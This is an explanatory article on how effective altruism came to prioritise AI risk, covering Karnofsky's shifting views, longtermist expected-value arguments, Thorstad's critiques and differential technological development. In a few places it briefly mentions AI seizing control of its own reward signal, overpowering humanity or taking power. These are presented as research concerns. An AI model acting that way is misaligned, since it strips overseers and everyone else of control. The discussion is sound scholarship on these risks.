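# Effective altruism and the control of powerful technology: its questions, its research and its critics

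## What is effective altruism, and how did it come to ask about technology?

Effective altruism, or EA, is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and then doing it. The name also refers to the movement that formed around this project in the late 2000s, chiefly in Britain and the United States. Its members work on seemingly unrelated problems, such as malaria, factory farming, pandemics and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They choose these through what they call cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problems and asking which should get additional money or work. The movement began with poverty and disease. Some members later came to spend their careers on technology, partly because of arguments for doing so and partly because of the people they met.

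### Giving, and where to give

Effective altruism's moral starting point was a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, "Famine, Affluence and Morality". As EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* retells it, most people who passed a child drowning in a shallow pond would feel obliged to wade in, even if it ruined their suit. The principle behind that judgment is that anyone who can relieve another person's extreme suffering with little sacrifice ought to do so. Singer thought the principle applied just as strongly at a distance, so he concluded that people with money for luxuries have a duty to help strangers who are dying of poverty and disease abroad.

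This is a reason to give, but it leaves open where to give. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which researches how much good particular charities do. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told the news agency AFP that earlier evaluators had looked at things like overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Sixty-four people joined in the first year. Ord had calculated that if he kept living like a student throughout his academic career, he could pay to cure some 42,000 people of blindness, at about £24 each. In 2011 Giving What We Can and a new careers project, 80,000 Hours, needed a legal parent organisation, and 17 people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. They had not meant the name for public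 use, but it caught on.

### Comparing causes in numbers

Comparing malaria charities is already hard, and comparing malaria with something that may never happen requires a further tool called expected value. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, rescuing ten people for certain has the same expected value as a one-in-ten chance of rescuing a hundred.

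Effective altruists usually rank problems by three criteria. Importance is how much good a full solution would do. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already attracts, which matters because the first money spent on a problem tends to achieve more than money added later. The comparison below uses invented figures and assumes that results rise in proportion to spending.

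| | A known disease | A possible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over ten years | 500,000 | 1,000,000 (a 0.1% chance of a billion) |
| Present spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Share of the problem that a 1% rise in spending removes | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Rise in spending from an extra $10 million | 1% | 100% |
| Expected deaths that the $10 million prevents | 500 | 10,000 |

The catastrophe is twice as important as the disease, a tenth as tractable and a hundred times as neglected, so money spent on the catastrophe does twenty times as much good. But the figure of 10,000 lives saved is an average, based on one chance in 100,000 of saving a billion people, and in nearly every case the money saves nobody. The tractability figure is also a guess that no trial can test, and if it is twenty times too high, money does the same amount of good in either cause.

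### The circles that brought in technology

The charity evaluators picked up the worry about AI from the rationalist community, an online movement that formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rationalists tried to state their reasons explicitly and to put probabilities on their beliefs. Yudkowsky had warned since the 2000s that a machine much smarter than people might wipe out humanity, and his Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on preventing this.

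Transhumanists, who want to use technology to change human nature and overcome its limits, contributed a picture of how large the future might be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, argued in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" that humanity might one day settle the stars and that every delay costs an immense number of happy lives. He concluded that someone who wants the greatest total welfare should above all reduce existential risk. (Whether this ancestry makes effective altruism itself transhumanist is a separate dispute.)

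Four terms recur throughout the subject. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) defined this last term for his colleagues' use in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

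### Karnofsky's refusal

Karnofsky met people from the rationalist circle in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and accepted much of what they said from the start. In a June 2010 post, GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. In the same post, GiveWell advised that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor.

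He explained why to the institute's staff. In the interview notes that Karnofsky (2011) made public, the staff said they spent around $500,000 a year and were not yet asking for a recommendation. He agreed that an AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk, but he doubted the team. He wanted to see patents, commercial products or other achievements an outsider could recognise, and he put little weight on their publications, which were in philosophy. They replied that publishing general methods for building AI might bring on the danger they were trying to prevent. This answer was coherent but left donors with almost nothing to check.

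On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky gave his full reasons in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He first set out, as he understood it, the institute's argument that someone may build an artificial general intelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. The machine would act to maximise some quantity, its utility function, and people would be too weak to stop it. Most such functions would leave out nearly everything that people value, so somebody had to work out beforehand how to write a "Friendly" one.

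Karnofsky made three objections. In one, he put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute wrote such a function and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof. His reasons were that cryptographers' proofs of security often fail after years of scrutiny, and that nobody could test this one before switching the machine on.

Karnofsky then asked why the machine should act at all. He called software like Google Maps a tool, because it works out the best route and displays it but leaves the decision to the driver. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the result. Since nearly all software could run as a tool, he thought the institute was steering people toward the more dangerous design. Some of its supporters answered that people would build agents anyway, in a race for power. He replied that anyone so reckless would be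 unlikely to use a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy would be security against such people.

His last objection was that the scenario required a sudden jump from specialised programs to general intelligence. If progress came piecemeal, he thought, better tools would change the problem before the theory could be used. He put the chance that the theory would prove irrelevant or nonsensical at over 90%.

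He also doubted the organisation because it had few impressive endorsements and had lost $118,803 to a theft in 2009, against a budget of $541,080. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

Supporters also told Karnofsky that, with stakes this high, even a tiny chance of success would make the institute the best charity in the world. He rejected this as "Pascal's Mugging", the rationalists' own name for arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. The institute's staff rejected it too. Both sides wanted positive reasons to think the probability of success was substantial.

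Karnofsky's three objections were to a particular charity and its remedy. He did not claim in any of them that advanced AI is safe, and the first comes close to the opposite claim. In the same post, he called reducing existential risk a promising area for philanthropy.

### The reversal

By then GiveWell had begun working with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Their joint venture was named the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and has been called Coefficient Giving since late 2025. In 2016 Open Philanthropy published *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky's personal account of how his views changed there. He had held back because few people with relevant expertise shared the institute's fears. He had assumed that the experts knew of strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them.

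In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked on machine learning. He heard that their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject or feared looking unserious, and had no particular rebuttal in mind. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found it close to what the institute had been arguing without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it drew wide and often favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that there was a problem of aligning machines with human values. As far as Karnofsky saw, nobody in the field used his argument about tools and agents.

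In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run group, organised a conference in Puerto Rico, and an open letter accompanied it. Over 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Russell and all three founders of Google DeepMind were among them. The letter made a mild request for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Karnofsky did not take it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, but he thought it disproved his guess that the experts had a decisive objection they weren't voicing.

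His organisation still moved gradually. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called AI risk "highly important and worthy of investment" but ranked it behind biosecurity, partly because Elon Musk had just promised $10 million and the cause might no longer be neglected. Over the following months its staff reviewed the proposals that Musk's money had attracted. They judged that good ones would go unfunded, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, according to its grant page. On 17 September, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) announced that AI risk had become a higher priority.

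The full commitment came in May 2016, when Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made these risks a major priority for the year. On the three criteria, he rated the cause extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but argued that the stakes were high enough to justify the work in expected value. Tractability had been his biggest reservation, until conversations about open technical problems persuaded him that useful work could begin at once, such as designing systems that learn what people value or that will not seize control of their own reward signal. He also warned that publicity about the risks could produce bad regulation.

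On 6 September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) concluded in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that no mainstream field, academic or otherwise, was "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks. They raised both technical and social questions, were not tied to a recognisable near-term problem and did not fall within any branch of computer science. He therefore considered computer scientists' silence weak evidence that the worry was wrong.

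This is a reasonable inference, but if no field holds the expertise, no outside body can tell the people who have thought longest about the question that they are mistaken. Karnofsky named Bostrom and MIRI's staff as those people, and resolved to give more weight to arguments that effective altruists took seriously. He had also loosened his older rule of distrusting any project without feedback to correct it, a rule that had given GiveWell much of its credibility. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked with Bostrom at Oxford, and in the longer account for Open Philanthropy he raised the possibility that his new social circle had swayed him. He judged it a minor factor, but said he was not certain that he had been right to change his mind.

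### The collapse of FTX

Another large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, arrived a few years later. He said he had gone into finance to "earn to give", as some early effective altruists had done, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the salary. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested early in the AI company Anthropic, and became a respected figure in the movement. His FTX Foundation paid for many of its projects. In November 2022 the exchange went bankrupt, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Projects that had counted on his foundation lost their funding, and the movement's reputation was badly damaged. The fraud is relevant to how well a movement that prides itself on careful reasoning had judged one of its most prominent donors, and to how much it had come to depend on a few wealthy people, but not to whether AI is dangerous.

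### Who counts as an effective altruist

Effective altruism has no leader who could admit or expel anyone. Counts of its members come from surveys and estimates. In the first survey, in 2014, 813 people said they belonged. Of the respondents, 71% supported work on global poverty, and 54% supported work on at least one of the far future, AI risk or existential risk. The EA Forum cites an estimate for 2019 of about 2,300 highly engaged members and between 4,700 and 10,000 members in all.

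Who belongs to the movement has since become a political question. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, September 2026) reported on an effort to cast Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the face of AI "doomerism". Official US Defense Department accounts have spread a slogan setting Americanism against effective altruism, according to La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026).

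Amodei says he is not part of the movement, but he has close ties to it. He once shared a home with Karnofsky, who is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic. In 2015, as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, Amodei helped review the proposals for its first large AI grant. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reported in January 2026 that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though many rich people with no connection to effective altruism have made large pledges too. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he identified as a member but objected to many of the movement's ideas. If membership depends on how people describe themselves, as it did in the 2014 survey, Karnofsky was a member then and Amodei is not one now.

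## Why would preventing a technological catastrophe outrank helping people now?

The earlier comparison between a disease and a possible catastrophe counted only the people who would die. The argument that drew many effective altruists from malaria to AI also counts everyone who would then never be born. There could be so many of them that even slightly reducing the chance of extinction seems to do more good than any charity for the living. How much more depends mostly on what happens after this century. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) showed that most of the advantage disappears if the danger continues.

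### The argument from the size of the future

The moral premise is that a person's welfare counts equally no matter when they live. If we valued a life 1% less for each year further in the future, a life a thousand years from now would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of one today, and the distant future would hardly matter. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) accept that even a modest annual discount would defeat their argument, but few moral philosophers defend one. Greaves and MacAskill also initially assume that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, so an extra happy life makes the world better.

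The next step is to estimate how many people are still to come. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, roughly as long as a mammal species lasts, with ten billion lives in each century, the total is a hundred trillion (10¹⁴). Settling the Milky Way would allow 10³⁶ lives, and conscious computer programs could raise that to 10⁴⁵. Greaves and MacAskill take 10²⁴ as their main estimate. They consider it low, because even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way would add 10³² expected lives. Readers who distrust such scenarios can use the hundred trillion instead.

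The argument also requires a real chance of losing this future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad quotes that figure alongside Ord's estimates for the coming century of one in ten thousand for natural dangers, such as asteroids, and one in a thousand for climate change. Nearly all the rest must therefore come from other human causes, and Ord attributes much of it to bioterrorism and to AI whose goals conflict with ours. For AI alone, Greaves and MacAskill cite expert estimates of between 1% and 10%, including a median of 5% among 352 AI researchers. (How far anyone should trust such estimates is a separate question.)

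Finally, people must be able to lower the risk. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard data on what money achieves in AI safety. They assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, well below the experts' range, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred, which lowers the risk by one in 100,000. Each $100 is then worth a trillion lives on their main estimate of the number of future lives, and 100 lives on their smallest. Bed nets against malaria save a life for roughly $4,000, so the same $100 spent on them saves about 0.025 lives.

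On the smallest estimate, AI is the only one of their three examples in which extra money would save more lives than bed nets, and it is also the example with the least evidence behind it. By their figures, $100 of further work on detecting large asteroids would save 0.00003 lives, and $100 of pandemic preparedness would save 0.02.

This makes AI safety the better use of money, but it doesn't yet make funding it a duty. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a better option becomes a duty when the stakes are very high, no serious moral rule forbids it and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. If someone has already decided to give money away and is only choosing where, their choice easily meets the last two conditions.

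### Why safety comes before speed

The size of the possible future might seem a reason to settle space quickly. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even if all of them would be biological. By that measure, few charities could do as much good as bringing settlement forward by one second.

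Bostrom still put safety first, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future lasts one billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of it, and an extra percentage point of risk of losing everything is an expected loss of the same size. He therefore held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. Nothing people do now is likely to delay space settlement by more than decades, so almost any effect on the risk matters more than the effect on timing. This argument supports delaying a technology only if the delay lowers the risk, and someone has to show that separately for each technology.

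### What one safer century is worth

These sums assume that if humanity survives the present danger, it will live out its whole immense future. Thorstad dropped that assumption but kept the longtermists' ethics, including total welfare and expected value. He began with a model from Ord in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction.

If humanity gets through the present century, it gains *v*. It then has a chance of 1 − *r* of gaining *v* again in the next century, and so on:

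*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*, so the gain is:

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on *r*. If *r* is 20%, surviving the century is worth 5*v*. Cutting the risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, for a gain of 0.1*v*. If *r* were 2%, survival would be worth 50*v*, but cutting the risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain would still be 0.1*v*. When the risk is higher, the project prevents more of it, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would gain only *v*.

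People who want the world to take extinction seriously usually argue that the risk is high. In this model, a higher risk doesn't strengthen their case if a given effort reduces the risk by a fixed fraction, and it weakens their case if the effort reduces the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 2% but only 0.05*v* when it is 20%.

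Thorstad also tried assumptions more favorable to reducing risk, keeping the risk at 20% per century and the cut at a tenth. The gain rises from 0.1*v* to 0.5*v* if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, and to 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of time. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only five-ninths of *v*, because humanity would still face an 18% risk each century.

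### Does the danger end?

The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. If the risk is still 20% this century but falls to 0.1% a century afterwards, surviving this century is worth 1,000*v*. Reducing this century's risk by two percentage points is then worth 20*v*, two hundred times the gain under constant risk.

The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous period the "time of perils". Both its length and how safe the world is afterwards matter. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% a century while the perils last. Thorstad gives the figures for two centuries and longer, and the one-century column follows from his formula.

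| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

If the danger lasts twenty centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, so surviving the first century achieves little. The argument that preventing a catastrophe now has astronomical value therefore works only if the danger is brief and lasting safety follows.

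Sagan and Ord hoped the risk would fall because they thought humanity's wisdom might catch up with its power. Ord imagines humanity maturing as a person does, becoming more patient and united. Thorstad objects that neither of them explains how this maturing would reduce the risk so much. If a country with 5% of the world's people joined all the others under one government, that government would have twenty times as many people to protect, so he estimates that reducing the risk would be about twenty times as important to it. That is a large change, but the argument requires one several orders of magnitude larger.

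Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a more definite mechanism in 2020. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. In his model, the risk may rise for centuries but eventually falls toward zero. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for a time of perils. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas longtermists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could steer one toward Earth. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, but in practice each country would prefer to leave a global good like safety to the others.

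Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but those make up a tiny part of the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates. An AI that could overpower everyone on Earth could probably overpower a colony on Mars too.

AI might end the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every other risk, though who should hold such power is a separate question. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside as too complicated for his paper. It is the most important one for anyone deciding whether to work on AI, because making advanced AI safe might be what ends the danger. There is a reason to doubt all these hopes, however. The risk is thought to be high now because technology keeps giving people new means of destruction, and that suggests it will be higher later.

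A longtermist need not be certain that the danger will end. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The expected gain is about 2.1*v*, roughly twenty times the gain under constant risk. But the less likely lasting safety is, the more the case depends on a small chance of a large gain.

### Other dangers and fewer births

In a companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examined published estimates of what risk reduction is worth. In one, Bostrom (2013) supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, making 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. That cut is harder to achieve than it sounds, because for humanity to have even a one in a hundred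 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk has to stay at about two in a million per century throughout, which nobody alive today can arrange.

Other estimates treat one danger as if it were the only one. In one of three models, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from disease by 1% would save a year of human life for every $18 to $50. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years and that the cut would apply in every century. Thorstad set the risk from all dangers at 20% a century and applied the cut only to this century. A year of life then cost between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 through the best global health charities.

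There may also be far fewer future people to save. Women worldwide now have an average of about 2.3 children, and in most rich countries the average has for decades been too low to sustain the population. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if the world average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Thorstad allows that this projection could be wrong. It also need not apply to computer minds, which their makers might program to multiply until they fill the available space. He observes that someone who wants a huge population might then care more about the safety of digital minds than the safety of human beings.

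The next table applies these corrections to Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI, that spending $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000.

| Lives at stake in this century's survival | Lives that $100 of AI safety saves |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (their main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁴ (their smallest estimate) | 100 |
| 50 billion (10 billion a century, with a 20% risk in every century) | 0.05 |
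| 20 to 30 billion (all future births if fertility stays low) | 0.02 to 0.03 |

Bed nets save 0.025 lives. In either of the lower rows, AI safety and bed nets do about equally well, and the comparison depends on a guess about AI that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Thorstad accepts that more spending on existential risk could be quite valuable, but he objects to the claim that it is astronomically more valuable than anything else.

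### A tiny chance of a vast benefit

Some critics reject the use of expected value here, whatever the numbers. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. This is the kind of argument, known as Pascal's Mugging, that both Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute's staff had refused to rely on.

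Beckstead and Thomas, in a 2020 paper that Greaves and MacAskill cite, described a problem with refusing long shots. They imagined a long series of gambles that starts with a certain, modest benefit. Each gamble is very slightly less likely to pay out than the one before but has a much larger prize. Someone who accepts every exchange gives up the certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Someone who stops must at some point turn down a larger prize, however large, because it is very slightly less likely, which also seems unreasonable.

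Greaves and MacAskill add that the probabilities are not so small for a whole society. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. The billion dollars in their example has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is ten times as large. A single donor who gives $10,000 at the same rate has a one in ten billion chance, which is too small for the comparison with everyday precautions to hold. Greaves and MacAskill regard the objection about small probabilities as one of the most plausible ways their case could fail.

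### Acting without knowing the effects

Even a trip to the shops changes who meets whom, and so who will be alive centuries from now. Greaves and MacAskill set such effects aside because nobody has reason to expect them to be good rather than bad, and they therefore cancel out when someone compares two options.

Their more troubling example is a medieval altruist who wanted to improve the distant future, and who might have helped to spread Christianity by force and never thought of supporting science. People today may be overlooking something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that everyone has to act on present estimates, with some allowance for the unforeseen. They also argue that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Donors who remain unsure can pay for research into the question or save their money until someone knows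 more.

But it is not obvious that such research helps. The Singularity Institute's own staff told Karnofsky that publishing their methods might bring on the danger. Thorstad also doubts the calculations. Leading estimates left out several factors, each big enough to change the answer, so there are probably others that nobody has noticed.

### People who may never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so they lose nothing. Bostrom accepted that on such a view extinction mainly harms the living. He put the loss at around 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. That made preventing extinction very important but "not completely dominating", and comparable to fighting poverty and disease.

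Greaves and MacAskill reply by shifting the goal from survival to the quality of the future. They argue that AI differs from an asteroid because the future might still contain enormous numbers of conscious beings, including digital ones, if an AI seized power or a dictator used one to rule permanently. Those beings' lives could go well or badly, and someone who does not care whether they come to exist can still want their lives to go well if they do.

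A stricter person-affecting view rejects even that, because different AI outcomes would bring different individuals into existence, so none of them would be worse off than they would otherwise have been. Greaves and MacAskill think this reasoning has implausible implications. Climate policy also changes who will be born, and most of the damage from warming will fall on people not yet alive, but governments surely still have a duty to limit warming.

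### Counting only people alive today

A simpler case for working on AI risk does not depend on future generations. If AI could kill everyone within the next few decades, the eight billion people now alive have reason enough to prevent it. Thorstad's models do not count against this argument, and he says some efforts may be worth their cost even if only people alive today are considered.

Whether AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bed nets depends on how high the risk is. At Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure of 0.1%, a billion dollars that prevents one catastrophe in a hundred saves an expected 80,000 people alive today. That is 0.008 lives for each $100, about a third of what bed nets achieve. The two save equally many at a risk of roughly 0.3%. At 1%, AI safety saves 0.08 lives for each $100, and at 10% it saves 0.8, 32 times as many as bed nets. If the experts' range is right,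 the case for AI safety succeeds without any premise about the distant future.

The comparison also depends on the guess about how much money can reduce the risk. If a billion dollars prevents only one catastrophe in a thousand, the risk has to be about 3% before AI safety matches bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill made their guess when the only major foundation focused on the problem was spending under $30 million a year on it, and an extra billion achieves less as others spend more. The catastrophe must also happen within the lifetimes of people alive today, and it must kill them. An AI that took power and left them comfortable would do much less harm by this measure. Counting years of life instead of lives would favour bed nets somewhat more, since a young child saved from malaria usually has more than 40 years to live.

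People who accept only this case, which counts only those now alive, must also weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the deaths that a delay in technology would cause. Bostrom allowed that advanced technology might enormously extend the lives of people who would otherwise die of old age. A longtermist would accept a delay of ten million years to remove one percentage point of risk, but even fifty years would be too long for most people now alive.

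## Can anyone choose the order in which technologies arrive?

Delaying all technology equally may make nobody safer. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2040 and the protection against it in 2050, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The chance of a catastrophe before the protection arrives is 9.6%. If the protection arrives five years sooner, or the danger five years later, that chance falls to 4.9%. If both arrive five years later, it stays at 9.6%, because the gap between them is still ten years.

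In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers. But he thought people could still influence how fast each technology arrived, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, a policy he called differential technological development. He wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before new biological weapons. He also wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, because humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and a superintelligence could help with the dangers of nanotechnology.

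In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute widened the idea to also cover science and philosophy, because they feared that humanity's power was growing faster than its wisdom. They called their version differential intellectual progress. Applied to AI, it means that work on safety should outpace work on capability, so that the first superhuman AI is safe.

Changing the order in which technologies arrive could change which things happen, but speeding everything up equally would leave the order the same. An EA Forum summary, *Differential technological development*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying that if the world of 1900 had magically replaced the world of 1800, the same things would have happened in the long run, a hundred years sooner.

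### If everything gets built in the end

Bostrom later turned his premise into the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg illustrates this with Leonardo's flying screw, which anticipated the helicopter by centuries, and with the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991. Such examples are weak evidence for the conjecture because they include only things that somebody eventually made.

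Sandberg also gives a reason to expect completion, which he, Bostrom and Thomas Douglas call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose twenty laboratories could each build something harmful, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 64%. With a hundred laboratories, it is over 99%. Protective technology benefits in the same way, because a single willing funder may be enough to get it started.

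The record of bans is mixed. The United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed, because code is easy to copy and send. An international protocol of 1995 prohibited blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, which hardly anyone wanted. None of the bans Sandberg examined was fully effective, but he concludes from cases like these that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight.

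In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that opposition to nuclear power stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of reactor by making them too expensive to develop, even though no law banned them. He also points to ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. The US government pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen guesses that a rival could need well over a decade to catch up.

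The completion conjecture sets no date, so a ban that has held for fifty years does not refute it. For the same reason, it is a poor argument against bans. In the example above, a leaky ban that delayed the danger from 2040 to 2050 would close the gap completely, even if somebody built the dangerous technology in 2051.

Scientists facing budget cuts often argue that blocking research is futile because someone else will do it. Bostrom noticed that they almost never use this argument against budget increases. Self-interest is one explanation, but he also offered a more respectable one. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that invents it and a larger harm to the whole world. If others will build it, the harm will happen anyway, so each country may as well take the benefit. If every country reasons this way, the technology gets built as they predicted, though an agreement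 between them could prevent it.

There is also evidence that people can influence when useful inventions arrive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), in Washington, attributes part of the delay in mRNA vaccines to their reputation. DNA vaccines had disappointed people in the 1990s, and many scientists thought mRNA was too fragile for mass manufacture, so interest and funding stayed low. Opinions like these could have changed years earlier or later. Sandberg imagines a larger change of order, in which vaccines came before long sea voyages and the peoples of the Americas escaped the epidemics that Europeans brought.

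### From a principle to a method

To put the idea into practice, someone has to decide which technologies to hold back and which to advance. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) model their approach on climate policy, in which governments have supported solar power as well as restricting pollution. They start with a technology that raises a particular risk, look for existing or possible technologies that would lower that risk, and ask whether anyone can foresee the effects well enough and shift the timing. If so, research funders, regulators, philanthropists or companies can delay the risky technology or advance the ones that reduce the risk.

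One proposed biological technology is a vaccine that spreads by itself. An engineered virus would pass between wild animals and immunise them, making a disease less likely to jump to people. The table applies the four categories that Sandbrink and colleagues define.

| Kind of technology | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Does gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | The self-spreading engineered virus |
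| Safety | Reduces the harm by modifying the risky technology | A virus that does not pass on its engineered changes |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without modifying the risky technology | Broad vaccines for people and faster detection of outbreaks |
| Substitute | Gives a similar benefit with less risk | A way to vaccinate the animals without a virus |

The danger is fairly easy to foresee here because the ability to spread defines the technology. Knowing how to engineer a virus that spreads well could also help someone who wanted to start a pandemic. Funders can affect the timing too. In his thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (2023), Sandbrink suggests that when two projects are both close to getting a grant, the funder should choose the one that is harder to misuse. This would give researchers a reason to propose safer projects without any bans.

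The hardest part is finding a good substitute. A self-spreading vaccine is attractive because nobody has to reach every bat or rodent. A substitute that requires people to do that loses most of the benefit, and someone will still want the self-spreading vaccine. Solar power succeeded because it became a good substitute. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative shipments. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost nine-tenths, so early subsidies made later ones less necessary.

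Sandbrink and colleagues have since made their claims more modest. The 2022 abstract of *Differential technology development* proposes a "principle". A December 2023 revision presents the approach as one lens among others, useful for generating options that people must then evaluate more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, Sandbrink's *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), drops the old name.

### An invention with no defence

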